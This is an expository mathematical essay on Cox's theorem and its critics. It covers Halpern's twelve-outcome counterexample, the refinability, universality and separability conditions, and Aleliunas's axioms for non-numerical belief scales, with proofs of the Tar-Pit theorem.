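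Three tosses are enough to defeat the twelve-outcome reasoner. That example avoids a contradiction only because (3/5, 5/11, 11/19) is not a constrained triple, since no event has belief 3/5 given outcome 4 alone. Now suppose someone also tosses a fair coin three times, and that the tosses have nothing to do with the twelve outcomes. Name five of the eight possible results, and let R be the event that one of these five occurs. Let C be the event that one of the first three on the list occurs. Given R, the belief in C is 3/5. This gives the chain

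U₁: outcome 4, 5 or 6, and R

U₂: outcome 4 or 5, and R

U₃: outcome 4, and R

U₄: outcome 4, and C.

The successive beliefs are 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, so the missing triple now occurs. The belief in U₃ given U₁ is 5/19, and the reasoner's beliefs about outcomes 10 to 12 require F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, so the belief in U₄ given U₁ must be (3 − δ)/19. But the belief in U₄ given U₂ is 3/11, and the beliefs about outcomes 7 to 9 require F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, so the belief in U₄ given U₁ must also be 3/19, which is impossible.

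The reasoner cannot avoid this by treating the coin as slightly unfair, because if the belief in C were very close but not equal to 3/5, a continuous F would still give one result near (3 − δ)/19 and another near 3/19.

The reasoner can have beliefs about the tosses, but then no single F fits all the beliefs, which violates Cox's demand about conjunctions. Halpern's example meets that demand only if the reasoner considers no coins.

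Terenin and Draper used repeated situations instead of coins. Their axiom says that if someone's beliefs about a situation meet the other axioms, then beliefs about two independent runs of it must meet them too. The belief that V holds on one run and V' on the other is F applied to the two separate beliefs. They argued that one can always ask what would happen if the same event occurred again.

Their axiom also excludes the twelve-outcome reasoner, because considering two runs of the example is enough to produce the contradiction. Given that the second run ends in outcome 1 or 2, the belief that it ends in outcome 1 is 3/5, so this run can replace the tosses in the chain above.

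Halpern objects that Theorem 4 requires us to extend our beliefs to events that never interested us, and that the extension must preserve all of Paris's conditions.

### One product function for every subject

Theorem 5 adds no events to a problem, but assumes that Bel is defined on a whole family of sets of outcomes and that the same F and S work for all of them. Density then has to hold only across the family, meaning that for any three numbers, some set in the family must contain a suitable chain. Each set can be finite as long as the family is infinite. The theorem yields one rescaling for the whole family, so a belief of 0.7 about a horse race and a belief of 0.7 about a diagnosis become the same probability.

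A raffle with nineteen equally credible tickets shows what this rules out. The belief that one of five named tickets wins is 5/19. Given that one of them wins, the belief that it is one of three particular tickets among the five is 3/5. The unconditional belief that one of those three wins is 3/19, so F(3/5, 5/19) must be 3/19. The twelve outcomes require F(3/5, 5/19) to be (3 − δ)/19, so someone who reasons about both the raffle and the twelve outcomes needs two product functions.

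Halpern described this as "perhaps the most reasonable" way to get Cox's result. He thought it matched what Cox and Jaynes intended, and that a belief of 1/2 should have the same strength whatever the subject.

Van Horn (2003) made a similar assumption, which he called universality, but he varied the information instead of the subject. In his notation, A|X is the plausibility of a proposition A in a state of information X, which may include vague evidence as well as known facts. There must be a dense set of permitted values such that, for any y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the set, some consistent state of information X gives three propositions A₁, A₂ and A₃ with

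(A₁|X) = y₁, (A₂|A₁, X) = y₂ and (A₃|A₂, A₁, X) = y₃.

F and S must be the same in every state of information. Van Horn thought a general logic should at least handle three unrelated propositions with arbitrary plausibilities. His condition is slightly weaker. It allows a scale whose values are all rational numbers, for example, and excludes only scales with whole intervals of forbidden values.

Universality does not need infinitely many outcomes, since three propositions have at most eight combinations of truth values. Van Horn pointed out that a finite set of propositions has finitely many degrees of belief only if we also limit the states of information to a finite number. This restriction is easy to miss in Halpern's notation, which leaves the background information implicit.

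Snow had used the same idea to defend Cox's assumption for finite problems. Some events have objective chances, which a believer can adopt as degrees of belief. Since the world determines these chances, we cannot know in advance which values will arise, and each can be arbitrarily precise. Van Horn's example was the claim that a particular radioactive atom will decay within a given time. There are only two outcomes, but the right degree of belief depends on the half-life, which, before anyone measures it, could be any of a continuum of values.

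For readers who do not believe in objective chances, Van Horn adapted another of Snow's examples. Suppose all we know about a point is that it lies on the edge of a right triangle with a given width and height. As the triangle gets taller, our belief that the point lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly from near 0 towards 1/2, because the sloping side of a very tall triangle is almost as long as the vertical one. Van Horn wrote that the belief should rise to near certainty, which is true if we also know that the point is not on the sloping side. With that condition added, the example supports Van Horn's argument.

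Universality is easier to accept than Paris's condition, since it does not require anyone to think about infinitely many events at once. But it requires F to stay the same as the information changes. Halpern's reasoner has beliefs in only one state of information, and those beliefs do not show what F would be in another.

### Refinability in finite models

Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, looked for an assumption weak enough that someone with a finite problem might accept it. They call theirs refinability, and it has three parts:

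- Suppose a degree of belief p occurs somewhere in the model. Then for any possible event A, one can introduce a new subcase B such that the belief in B given A is p. Beliefs that do not involve B stay the same.
- If one introduces two subcases B and B' of A in this way, one can choose them to be information independent, which means that learning one does not change the belief in the other.
- If x and y are degrees of belief and x is less than S(y), one can introduce two subcases of A that exclude each other and have beliefs x and y given A.

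These conditions require neither a dense set of beliefs nor values that the reasoner does not already use. The authors justify them by arguing that whatever process led someone to hold a belief of strength p about one thing could be copied elsewhere. If adding the copy produces a contradiction, something was already wrong with the model.

The twelve-outcome model fails this test after one step. Its belief in outcome 1 given outcomes 1 and 2 is 3/5, so refinability lets us split outcome 4 into two cases, one of which has belief 3/5 given outcome 4. The chain from {4, 5, 6} to {4, 5} to outcome 4 to the new case then produces the same contradiction as the coin tosses.

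Refinability makes every triple of existing beliefs a constrained triple. Given x, y and z, we can give some event a subcase with belief z, give that subcase its own subcase with belief y, and give that one a subcase with belief x. F must therefore be associative at all the values that occur.

Information independence makes F symmetric. If B and B' are independent subcases of A with beliefs x and y, we can compute the belief in "B and B'" by starting with either one, so F(x, y) = F(y, x). In Aczél's theorem, symmetry followed from continuity and strict increase. A finite model gives continuity nothing to act on, so symmetry has to come from somewhere else. Subcases that exclude each other similarly give the laws for G, including

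F(G(x, y), z) = G(F(x, z), F(y, z)),

which corresponds to (x + y)z = xz + yz.

These laws are enough to prove the theorem for models with finitely many degrees of belief, provided F and G are strictly increasing. Without this condition, F could be min, which is associative and symmetric and so passes every refinement test.

The product rule shows why finiteness helps. Let d(x) be the amount of doubt in x, as in the proof of Aczél's theorem. We need doubts that add when beliefs combine, with more doubt for lower beliefs. For a finite model, this is a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. If the list has no solution, a standard theorem about linear inequalities says that some whole-number combination of its members adds up to a contradiction. In Halpern's example, the equations are

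d(3/5) + d(5/11) = d(3/11)

d(3/11) + d(11/19) = d(3/19)

d(5/11) + d(11/19) = d(5/19)

d(3/5) + d(5/19) = d((3 − δ)/19).

Substituting shows that d(3/19) and d((3 − δ)/19) both equal d(3/5) + d(5/11) + d(11/19). But they have to differ, because the beliefs differ.

Refinability turns any such contradiction among doubts into one among beliefs. For each doubt in the combination, we can add an independent subcase with the corresponding belief, so that the subcases form a long chain. F is associative and symmetric, so the order and grouping of the steps do not matter. F is also strictly increasing, so the inequalities in the combination would make the belief in some chain lower than itself, which is impossible. A refinable model with finitely many degrees of belief therefore always has a solution.

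Addition has to work on the same scale, so Arnborg and Sjödin extend the beliefs to a full number system in which F is multiplication and G is addition, much as one constructs fractions from whole numbers. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, have no sum, because no belief is greater than 1. But if we multiply each by 0.5, we can add 0.45 and 0.4 to get 0.85, and then let the pair (0.85, 0.5) stand for the missing number 1.7. The resulting system may contain infinitely small numbers, but ordinary probabilities can always replace them when the model is finite.

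### Separability in infinite models

Refinability is not enough for infinite models. Arnborg and Sjödin found a refinable one whose degrees of belief are real numbers but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. To exclude such cases, one can add a condition they call separability. Write xⁿ for the belief in a chain of n steps, each with belief x given the steps before it. Then for every x below y, and every c between impossibility and certainty, there must be whole numbers n and m such that

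xⁿ < cᵐ < yⁿ.

So we can distinguish any two beliefs by repeating them often enough and comparing the results with chains of c. With ordinary multiplication, c = 0.5 separates 0.7 from 0.75 when n = 2 and m = 1, because 0.7² = 0.49 < 0.5 < 0.5625 = 0.75².

The auditor with slight and grave doubts fails the test for x = 0.375, y = 0.5 and c = 0.75. A chain of 0.75s always stays above 0.5, and a chain of 0.5s never rises above it, so no choice of n and m works. Separability is weaker than continuity, because the rule that combines beliefs x and y, both below 1, into xy/2 passes the test even though it is discontinuous at certainty.

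Arnborg and Sjödin did not adopt it. They concluded that the theorem is false for infinite models and that a theory of rational belief should allow infinitely small degrees of belief.

### Are these requirements reasonable?

Halpern wrote in 1999 that he found none of the sufficient sets of assumptions particularly compelling, although he was "a fan of probability". His main complaint about the versions with coins and shared functions was that they rule out belief scales with only finitely many degrees. Van Horn replied that Halpern never explained why anyone would want such a scale. One possible reason is that people often express how strongly they believe something using a small set of phrases, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain".

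Strict increase conflicts with a finite scale of belief when chains of events can be long. If there are seven degrees of belief, a chain of eight doubtful steps cannot become less credible at every step. Halpern's reasoner can combine strict increase with finitely many degrees only because chains of events on twelve outcomes are short. Someone who wants a seven-point scale for all purposes should therefore object to strict increase, whether or not they accept density.

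Van Horn supported his demand for a general logic by comparing it to mathematics, which would have made little progress if every new field had required new rules of inference. This is a good reason to want a universal logic of belief, but it does not show that one exists.

The argument for F provides a better reason to accept the coin tosses. Halpern called Cox's two demands "very reasonable" if one accepts that beliefs are real numbers. The examples that support the demand about conjunctions, such as the bank statement, do not depend on how many other things the reader of the statement has in mind. It would be odd if belief in a conjunction depended on just two other beliefs but stopped doing so once somebody tossed a coin. Someone who accepts the demand as a principle of reasoning should expect it to still hold when irrelevant events are added. One can still dispute whether our beliefs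 about every subject are precise enough to compare with beliefs about coins, but this was already part of the assumption that beliefs are real numbers.

Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, gave a different account of why Cox did not worry about the problem. In this account, Cox's 1978 paper omits the assumption that F is associative for all values because it had become superfluous. Like George Pólya, Cox had come to see the rules of probability as relationships between variables, and he now stated which values those variables could take. On this view, the rules resemble a law relating the pressure and volume of a gas, which also covers pressures that nobody has measured. But this assumes that a belief could take any of the values allowed for the variables, so it is a version of the density condition and needs the same defence.

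Halpern's follow-up note shifted the dispute to the longer equation for S, which is also missing from the 1978 paper. Snow (2002), in *Associativity and normative credal probability*, attributed the equation's disappearance to advances in knowledge since 1946 and to changes in Cox's research interests. He also argued that other routes from associativity to probability avoid functional equations, which makes them easier to apply to finite problems. He wrote that one could assemble a discrete counterpart of Cox's theorem from results in print since 1959. Van Horn later dropped the density assumption as well. His theorem in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) applies to finite problems and does not assume that F exists.

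Van Horn took for granted the aim of finding a single logic for all subjects, which Norton rejects in *Why Not Bayes*. Norton argues that any logic of induction restricts what can happen more than logical consistency does, so it applies only where the facts fit the restriction, and different subjects may need different logics. If he is right, there is no reason to expect the same F to apply to a raffle, the origin of the universe and a criminal trial.

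Norton also predicts that proofs of this kind lead to an endless search for reasons, because premises as strong as the conclusion need their own defence, which brings in further premises. His example is the premise that degrees of belief are real numbers. Cox supported it with the analogy of the stairway. Jaynes then argued that a reasoning robot would have to represent plausibility by some physical quantity, although computers can represent many things besides single numbers. Jaynes later added a further argument in an appendix, which Norton also finds inadequate.

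The reasons offered for accepting associativity have also shifted from density to the idea of a universal logic. Norton concludes that it is safer to assume probability from the start, because a proof from stronger premises only adds ways to be wrong. The only benefit of such a proof is psychological, since some people may find its premises more appealing than its conclusion.

This criticism is correct for Theorem 3, since the premises about a single reasoner are equivalent to the conclusion. The premises about coins and refinements are stronger than the conclusion. For example, someone whose beliefs about a die are ordinary probabilities might refuse to think about coins, and would then satisfy the conclusion but not the premises.

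Yet a person can decide whether an irrelevant coin toss should upset their other beliefs without having an opinion on whether beliefs must be probabilities. This benefit is psychological only in the way that all persuasion is psychological. Arnborg and Sjödin made a similar point when critics said that they assumed too much. They remarked that the shortest list of axioms would contain only their conclusion, and they wanted compelling axioms rather than as few as possible.

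## Aleliunas's theorem on belief scales that need not be numbers

Halpern's lists of assumptions all start from a function that assigns real numbers to events, a premise that Norton said neither Cox nor Jaynes had properly defended. Romas Aleliunas, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, had already dropped it in 1988. In his theory, degrees of belief are marks that one can rank and combine, and a theorem states when such marks must behave like the numbers from 0 to 1. The full paper is in the Canadian Society for Computational Studies of Intelligence's *Proceedings of the Seventh Biennial Conference* (1988). Aleliunas's *A Summary of A New Normative Theory of Probabilistic Logic* (1988) restates the axioms with one correction and without the proof.

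### Degrees of belief as marks

Keynes had suggested recording only comparisons, such as "A given B is at least as probable as C given D", and B. O. Koopman studied this idea in more depth in 1940. Aleliunas recast it as algebra by introducing a separate mark for every belief function and every pair of claim and evidence. He treated a body of statistical knowledge as an ordering of these marks, in which marks that rank equally merge into one value. The results range from a scale where nothing merges, with as many values as conditional beliefs, to one with only "impossible", "certain" and "maybe". The real numbers come from one way of merging, and every other possible scale also comes from some way of merging, so starting with marks rules out no scale.

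Aleliunas also had a practical motive, since he saw no reason to use a scale finer than the decisions that depend on it require. His example is a machine that goes down a list of hypotheses and chooses the first one consistent with the evidence. It only has to tell possible hypotheses from impossible ones, so two values are enough.

### The twelve axioms

The axioms concern a family of belief functions that includes every one a rational person might have. All members share the same scale, product function F and negation function S. Below, Bel(V), written without evidence, means belief in V given a tautology such as "A or not A".

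Three axioms describe the scale and the claims:

1. The scale is partially ordered, so some pairs of values may be incomparable.
2. Claims are finite sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" from a countable stock of primitive claims, which are logically independent of one another.
3. Logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable, both as claims and as evidence.

Six more apply to each belief function Bel in the family:

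4. If U is a contradiction, then Bel(V|U) = Bel(V|V).
5. Bel(V and U|U) = Bel(V|U), and this is at most Bel(U|U).
6. Bel(V|V) is the same for every member of the family.
7. Bel(not V|U) = S(Bel(V|U)), provided U is not a contradiction, and S never increases.
8. Bel(V and V'|U) = F(Bel(V'|V and U), Bel(V|U)), and raising an argument of F never lowers the result. A conjunction is impossible only if one of its two steps is.
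9. If Bel(V|U) is at most Bel(V|not U), then Bel(V) lies between them.

The last three make the family large. For any distinct primitive claims A, B and C, and any values a, b and c on the scale, some member of the family has the beliefs listed, though each axiom may need a different member:

10. Bel(A) = a, Bel(B|A) = b and Bel(C|A and B) = c.
11. Bel(A|B) = Bel(A|not B) = a and Bel(B|A) = Bel(B|not A) = b.
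12. Bel(A) = a and Bel(A and B) = b, whenever b is at most a.

Axiom 4 gives certainty a single value. If U is a contradiction, "V and U" is the same claim as U, so axiom 5 makes Bel(V|U) equal to Bel(U|U) for every V. By axiom 4, Bel(V|U) also equals Bel(V|V). Every claim is therefore believed to the same degree given itself, and axiom 6 extends this to the whole family. We write 1 for this value and 0 for S(1).

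The correction in the summary adds an exception for contradictory evidence to axiom 7. Without it, S(1) would have to be 1, because on contradictory evidence every claim has belief 1, including both V and "not V". On any other evidence S(1) is 0. The top and bottom of the scale would then be equal, so only a scale with a single value could satisfy the axioms.

The axioms don't require continuity, which has no obvious meaning for marks, or strict increase, and they include no sum function. Aleliunas left additivity out because it "essentially forces probabilities to be numbers". That claim is too strong without further conditions, since *Scaled Boolean Algebras*, a later theory of partially ordered scales, includes a form of addition and has scales whose values are not numbers. Axiom 9 partly replaces addition. Aleliunas illustrated it with a player who will almost certainly win the game if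 a coin lands heads, and is still likely to win if it lands tails. The player's chances before the toss must lie between "likely" and "almost certain", and this conclusion doesn't require numbers.

Axiom 12 is harder to accept than it looks. Aleliunas defended it with a weather example: someone who has a degree of belief in March winds, and another in March winds followed by April showers, must have some degree of belief in April showers given March winds. This is persuasive if the person already holds the first two beliefs, but the axiom also requires that any two values on the scale could be such a pair, provided the second is no higher than the first. So if a scale contains "very likely" and "likely", it must also contain a value that combines with "very likely" to give "likely", whether or not anyone has a use for it.

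### Models of the axioms

Aleliunas gave three main models. One has only the values 0 and 1, and its beliefs follow ordinary true-or-false logic. Another uses the real numbers from 0 to 1, with multiplication for F and 1 − x for S.

The remaining model imitates how people talk about probability in English. It starts with two marks, LIKELY and UNLIKELY, where UNLIKELY is S(LIKELY) and ranks below it, and both lie strictly between 0 and 1. One then adds all products and negations of existing values. Whenever p ranks no higher than q and no existing value r satisfies F(r, q) = p, one adds a new value that does. Two values are comparable only if their ranking follows from these rules.

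Most of the added values have no English names, which Aleliunas did not see as a problem, and some pairs are incomparable. For example, two successive steps that are each LIKELY give the value F(LIKELY, LIKELY), and nothing determines whether it ranks above UNLIKELY. If LIKELY were 0.9, F(LIKELY, LIKELY) would be 0.81 and UNLIKELY would be 0.1, so F(LIKELY, LIKELY) would rank higher. If LIKELY were 0.6, the values would be 0.36 and 0.4, and it would rank lower.

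One can still reason on this scale. Aleliunas took three premises: it may be cloudy, rain is LIKELY if it is cloudy, and the street is certain to get wet if it rains. The third premise makes rain with a dry street impossible, so clouds, rain and a dry street together are impossible too. By axiom 8, at least one of these must then be impossible: clouds, rain given clouds, or a dry street given clouds and rain. The first two are possible, so the third is impossible, and the street is certain to get wet given clouds and rain. Belief in "rain and a wet street" given clouds is F(1, LIKELY), which is LIKELY, so a wet street is at least LIKELY given clouds. It may be more than LIKELY, because the street could get wet in some other way.

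### The Tar-Pit Theorem

Aleliunas's theorem states that if the twelve axioms hold, two conditions are equivalent:

- The scale is totally ordered and Archimedean, so repeated products of any value below 1 eventually fall below any value above 0.
- One can label its values with numbers from 0 to 1 so that the order stays the same, F becomes multiplication and S becomes 1 − x.

The labels need not include every number from 0 to 1. The labelling implies the conditions on the scale, because any two numbers are comparable and the powers of a number below 1 shrink towards 0. The converse is harder to prove.

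The name is a joke about getting stuck in something old. Aleliunas used the theorem against newer theories of belief. He was not surprised that Henry Kyburg had translated Shafer's theory into the language of ordinary probability, or that Heckerman had done the same for the "certainty factors" of the expert system MYCIN. But the theorem does not explain Kyburg's result. Shafer's theory has no negation function, so it fails axiom 7, and Kyburg's translation used sets of probability functions, which the theorem does not cover. Aleliunas's objection to fuzzy logic is better. Fuzzy logic takes belief in a conjunction to be the smaller of the two separate beliefs, so for a fair coin, "heads and tails" would be as credible as "heads".

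### Associativity and division

The proof begins by showing that F is associative. Take any three values a, b and c. Axiom 10 supplies a belief function with Bel(A) = a, Bel(B|A) = b and Bel(C|A and B) = c. Computing its belief in "A and B and C" in two ways, as with Cox's runner, gives

F(c, F(b, a)) = F(F(c, b), a).

Every triple of values on the scale is a constrained triple for some member of the family, so this step does not need the density and continuity that Paris used. As under Van Horn's universality, no single member has to cover infinitely many events.

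Below, ca and c · a both mean F(c, a). Since "V and V" is V, 1 · a = a, and taking a tautology as one of the claims gives a · 1 = a. By axiom 5, 1 is the highest value. Axiom 10 also ensures that every value occurs as a belief, so double negation gives S(S(x)) = x for every value x. S therefore strictly reverses the order, and 0 is the lowest value.

Axiom 12 makes division possible. If b is at most a, some member of the family has Bel(A) = a and Bel(A and B) = b, and its belief in B given A is a value c with ca = b. Without this property, an Archimedean scale may have no numerical labelling. An example is the earlier scale with slight and grave doubts, from which we deleted every value strictly between 1/2 and 1. It contains 0.5 and 0.375, but the only value that gives 0.375 when combined with 0.5 is 0.75, which we deleted.

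### Cancellation

It also follows that F is strictly increasing, which Aczél, Paris and Van Horn had to assume. Suppose that ca = c'a although c is below c'. By division, c = dc' for some value d. This d is not 1, or c would equal c'. Write x for c'a. Then

x = ca = dc'a = dx.

Repeatedly substituting dx for x gives x = dⁿx for every n. Since dⁿx is at most dⁿ, x is also at most dⁿ for every n. If x were not 0, some dⁿ would be below it by the Archimedean condition. Hence x = c'a = 0. By axiom 8 either c' or a is 0, and c' is not, because it ranks above c. So raising one argument of F raises the result unless the other argument is 0.

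The total order also matters here, because two different values c and c' could otherwise be incomparable. On the crude reasoner's scale, cancellation fails because d can be 1/2, whose powers never decrease.

### Hölder's theorem

In 1901 Otto Hölder proved that every Archimedean ordered group is a copy of some set of real numbers under addition. *Ordered groups and topology* (2015) describes the real numbers as universal for such groups. In a group, one can combine any two elements and undo any combination. Degrees of belief do not form a group, because adding another step cannot undo a doubtful one. But one can form fractions of beliefs, as one does with whole numbers, and apply Hölder's theorem to those. Adapting his proof to beliefs directly is just as easy.

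If the scale contains only 0 and 1, the labels are obvious. Otherwise, choose a value c strictly between them. Its powers fall at every step, and they eventually drop below any value other than 0. For any such value x and any whole number p, there is therefore exactly one whole number q with

cᑫ⁺¹ < xᵖ ≤ cᑫ.

For ordinary multiplication with c = 1/2 and x = 0.7, taking p = 10 gives x^10 ≈ 0.028. This lies between c^6 = 1/64 and c^5 = 1/32, so q = 5 and q/p = 0.5. For p = 100, q is 51 and the ratio is 0.51. As p grows, q/p approaches a limit d(x), here about 0.5146. As in the proof of Aczél's theorem, d(x) is the amount of doubt in x, measured in steps of belief c.

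Doubts add when beliefs combine. If q and r are the counts for x and y at the same p, then xᵖyᵖ lies between the powers of c with exponents q + r + 2 and q + r. The count for xy is therefore q + r or q + r + 1. When we divide by p and let p grow, the possible extra 1 disappears, and

d(xy) = d(x) + d(y).

Different beliefs have different amounts of doubt. If y is below x but not 0, then y = ex for some e below 1, so d(y) = d(e) + d(x). Some power eⁿ is at most c, so d(e) is at least 1/n, and d(y) is greater than d(x). Labelling each x with 2^(−d(x)), and 0 with 0, therefore preserves the order and turns F into multiplication. Aczél had used continuity to find roots of c and to separate neighbouring values. This proof replaces the roots with counting and separates the values by division.

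### Doing without axiom 11

Axioms 9 and 11 together make F symmetric. If A has belief a whether or not B is true, and B has belief b whether or not A is true, then axiom 9 gives A belief a without any evidence about B, and B belief b without any evidence about A. Belief in "A and B" is then both ab and ba.

The previous step used this symmetry, because (xy)ᵖ equals xᵖyᵖ only if the order of the factors is irrelevant. Aleliunas pointed out that the theorem survives without axiom 11, and an argument in Binder (2016), in *Non-Anomalous Semigroups and Real Numbers*, shows why. Suppose xy is at least yx. The power (xy)ᵖ is the string xyxy…xy. Moving every x to the left past the y's never lowers the result, and moving every x to the right never raises it, so

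yᵖxᵖ ≤ (xy)ᵖ ≤ xᵖyᵖ.

Both outer terms lie between the powers of c with exponents q + r + 2 and q + r, so the same counting argument applies. If yx is the larger, the inequalities reverse. Doubts therefore add even if we don't assume symmetry. This gives xy and yx the same amount of doubt, and since different values have different amounts, xy = yx.

We must also check cancellation on the other side. Suppose ac = ac' with c below c'. Writing c as dc' gives (ad)c' = ac', so ad = a by the cancellation already proved. Then a = adⁿ ≤ dⁿ for every n, so a = 0.

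Binder credits N. G. Alimov with the general result that an ordered system of this kind is symmetric if no two of its elements are infinitesimally close. Hölder assumed symmetry, according to *Groups, Orders, and Dynamics* (2014), which proves the theorem without it. The proof uses Axiom 9 for nothing else, so one can drop that axiom too. Axiom 9 then follows from the theorem, because Bel(V) becomes a weighted average of Bel(V|U) and Bel(V|not U).

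### Recovering 1 − x

The labels are now numbers, and it remains to show that S becomes 1 − x. Aleliunas's proof, in the appendix, stops once F is multiplication. This doesn't determine S, because (1 − x)/(1 + x) also reverses the order and is its own inverse.

The equations for S complete the proof. By axiom 12, for any two labels x and y with x at most y, some member of the family has x as its belief in "A and B" and y as its belief in B. The argument from events therefore establishes yS(x/y) = S(x)S(S(y)/S(x)) at every such pair with x below 1 and y above 0. Halpern's objection to imposing this equation on values that never occur does not apply here, because every value on Aleliunas's scale occurs.

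The earlier solution of these equations also needs the labels to be dense between 0 and 1. Suppose some label lies strictly between 0 and 1. There is no lowest such label, because the square of any such label is lower still. There is no highest either, because S reverses the order. These labels must therefore come arbitrarily close to 1. If their least upper bound were below 1, there would be two different labels so close to it that the smaller divided by the larger exceeded it, and by division that ratio is also a label. The powers of a label very close to 1 descend in very small steps, so the labels are dense. It follows, as in the section on negation, that S(x) = 1 − x after a suitable choice of power.

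### Doing without the rule about zero

Axiom 8 includes the rule that a product is 0 only if one of its factors is. Aleliunas noted that this rule is unnecessary as well. The earlier function that returns x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, shows the problem with breaking this rule. Let S(x) = 1 − x, and suppose that belief in B and belief in A given B are both 1/2. Then "A and B" and "B and not A" both have belief 0, so someone with these beliefs half believes B but regards both ways in which B could be true as impossible.

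In general, let Bel(B) = b and Bel(A|B) = a, and suppose that ab = 0. Then "not both A and B" has belief S(0) = 1. Since "not B" implies "not both", the product rule gives

S(b) = Bel(not B) = Bel(not B|not both) · 1.

So belief in "not B" given "not both" is S(b), and belief in B given "not both" is b. "B and not A" is the same claim as "B and not both", so belief in it is b · 1 = b. Computed directly from B, it is S(a)b. Hence

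b = S(a)b.

If a is not 0, then S(a) is below 1. Repeating the substitution gives b = S(a)ⁿb for every n, and the Archimedean condition forces b to be 0. So at least one of a and b is 0, as the rule requires.

Aleliunas instead reached this point by citing a theorem that Hölder found and A. H. Clifford later rediscovered, which leaves three kinds of Archimedean scale with division. The first is multiplication on the numbers between 0 and 1. The second is multiplication on the numbers from 1/e (about 0.37) to 1, with any smaller product replaced by 1/e. The third is like the second, but an extra bottom value replaces the products below 1/e. Aleliunas ruled out the second and third on the grounds that no function could reverse their order in the way that S does.

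That reason is not sufficient. Relabelling each x as exp(x − 1) turns the rule x + y − 1 into the truncated product with floor 1/e, and 1 − x reverses the order on the original labels. The equation b = S(a)b, which comes from events, excludes this scale. The citation is also less direct without axiom 11, because axiom 12 guarantees division on only one side. Satyanarayana (1978), in *Naturally totally ordered semigroups*, credits Hölder and Clifford with the general characterisation and treats a class of one-sided scales separately. The argument above shows that the theorem is correct, but its published proof has gaps in its treatment of S.

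Aleliunas also stated, without proof, that one could replace the Archimedean condition with cancellation, or with finite additivity and some minor adjustments. The claim about cancellation is false. One counterexample uses fractions of polynomials in a symbol ε, which is positive but smaller than every positive rational number. The fractions between 0 and 1, with the usual multiplication and 1 − x, form a totally ordered scale that satisfies the axioms and allows cancellation. But (1 − ε)ⁿ is at least 1 − nε, which is above 1/2 for every n, so the scale cannot be labelled with real numbers. Addition also works on this scale, so the adjustments for finite additivity would have to be more than minor.

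### Halpern's objection

Halpern listed Aleliunas's theorem among the versions of Cox's theorem that "succumb to the counterexample" with twelve outcomes. Axiom 10 shows that this is mistaken. Suppose that some family satisfying the axioms contains Halpern's reasoner. The numbers 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 are then values on its scale, so the family must also contain someone with

Bel(A) = 11/19, Bel(B|A) = 5/11 and Bel(C|A and B) = 3/5.

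This person may have beliefs about the weather and none about the twelve outcomes, but the whole family shares one F. F must therefore be associative at (3/5, 5/11, 11/19), which the reasoner's beliefs rule out. No family that satisfies the axioms can contain this reasoner, so the example does not contradict the theorem.

Halpern would have been right about a theory with only axioms 1 to 9. With the numbers from 0 to 1 as the scale and Halpern's F, the reasoner satisfies everything the axioms require of an individual belief function, including axiom 9. The scale is totally ordered, and repeated products of any value below 1 shrink to 0. Yet the beliefs cannot be rescaled into probabilities. The example therefore shows that the theorem depends on the assumptions about the size of the family.

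Those assumptions resemble Theorem 5 in Halpern's follow-up note, where the same F and S apply to a whole family of problems. Theorem 5 needs chains close to any three real numbers from 0 to 1, whereas Aleliunas required exact chains but only for values on the scale. His assumption therefore also makes sense if the scale has two values or if its values are words. Halpern's note does not mention Aleliunas, who had published this kind of assumption eleven years before the twelve-outcome example appeared in a journal.

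## Which scales meet Aleliunas's conditions

Aleliunas wanted scales no finer than the decisions that depend on them, and his simplest scale has only two values. His theorem leaves open which scales lie between that one and the full range from 0 to 1. It implies that on a totally ordered, Archimedean scale, multiplying two labels or subtracting one from 1 always gives another label on the scale. Many sets of numbers have this property, but axiom 12 also requires division, which rules out most of them.

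"Discrete" can mean that a scale has finitely many values, that every value has a next one above it, or that its values can be listed in a sequence. Apart from {0, 1}, scales that meet Aleliunas's conditions can be discrete only in the last sense.

### From division to fractions

Suppose the labels are closed under multiplication, 1 − x, and division of a smaller value by a larger one. They are then also closed under addition, as long as the sum is at most 1. If x is below 1 and x + y is at most 1, then y is at most 1 − x, so y/(1 − x) is on the scale, and

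x + y = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y/(1 − x)).

Here x and y are the beliefs in two mutually exclusive claims, and the product on the right is the belief that both are false. For a fair die, the claims could be "one" and "two or three", with x = 1/6 and y = 1/3. Given that the result isn't one, the belief in "two or three" is 2/5, and 1 − 5/6 · 3/5 = 1/2 = x + y. Aleliunas left out an addition axiom, but addition follows from his other axioms.

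Now suppose the scale contains some value t strictly between 0 and 1. Let s be the smaller of t and 1 − t, so s ≤ 1/2.

- Since s + s is at most 1, 2s is on the scale, and s/(2s) = 1/2.
- Multiplying 1/2 by itself gives 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any whole number n, some value u in this list is small enough that n copies of it add up to at most 1. Then u/(nu) = 1/n is on the scale.
- Adding j copies of 1/n gives j/n.

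The scale therefore contains every fraction between 0 and 1. If it contains 0.9, for example, it contains 0.1 and 0.2, and their quotient is 1/2. Adding three 1/4s gives 3/4, and dividing 1/4 by 3/4 gives 1/3.

The tenths 0, 0.1, …, 1 do not form such a scale, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 is not a tenth. Adding hundredths doesn't help, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 is not a hundredth. If we include all finite decimals, multiplication and 1 − x always work, but division can fail, as in 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. In Aleliunas's weather example, someone might believe in March winds to degree 0.3 and in March winds followed by April showers to degree 0.1. Their belief in showers given winds would then have to be 1/3. Finite decimals are valid probabilities, so anyone content with them should object to axiom 12 rather than to probability.

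Since there are fractions between any two numbers, the scale has no smallest step, no lowest value above impossibility and no highest value below certainty. Cho (2019), in *Effectuses in Categorical Quantum Foundations*, proved that in scales with a partial addition, a product and division, multiplying by any nonzero t copies the whole scale exactly onto the values from 0 to t. The scale therefore cannot be fine in one region and coarse in another, so someone who wants many grades of near-certainty but only a few grades of unlikelihood cannot satisfy axiom 12.

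### Scales as parts of number fields

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except 0 without leaving the system. The fractions and the real numbers are fields, but the whole numbers are not. A subfield of the real numbers is a set of real numbers that is itself a field. Aleliunas's theorem implies that, apart from {0, 1}, the possible scales are exactly the parts of such subfields that lie between 0 and 1.

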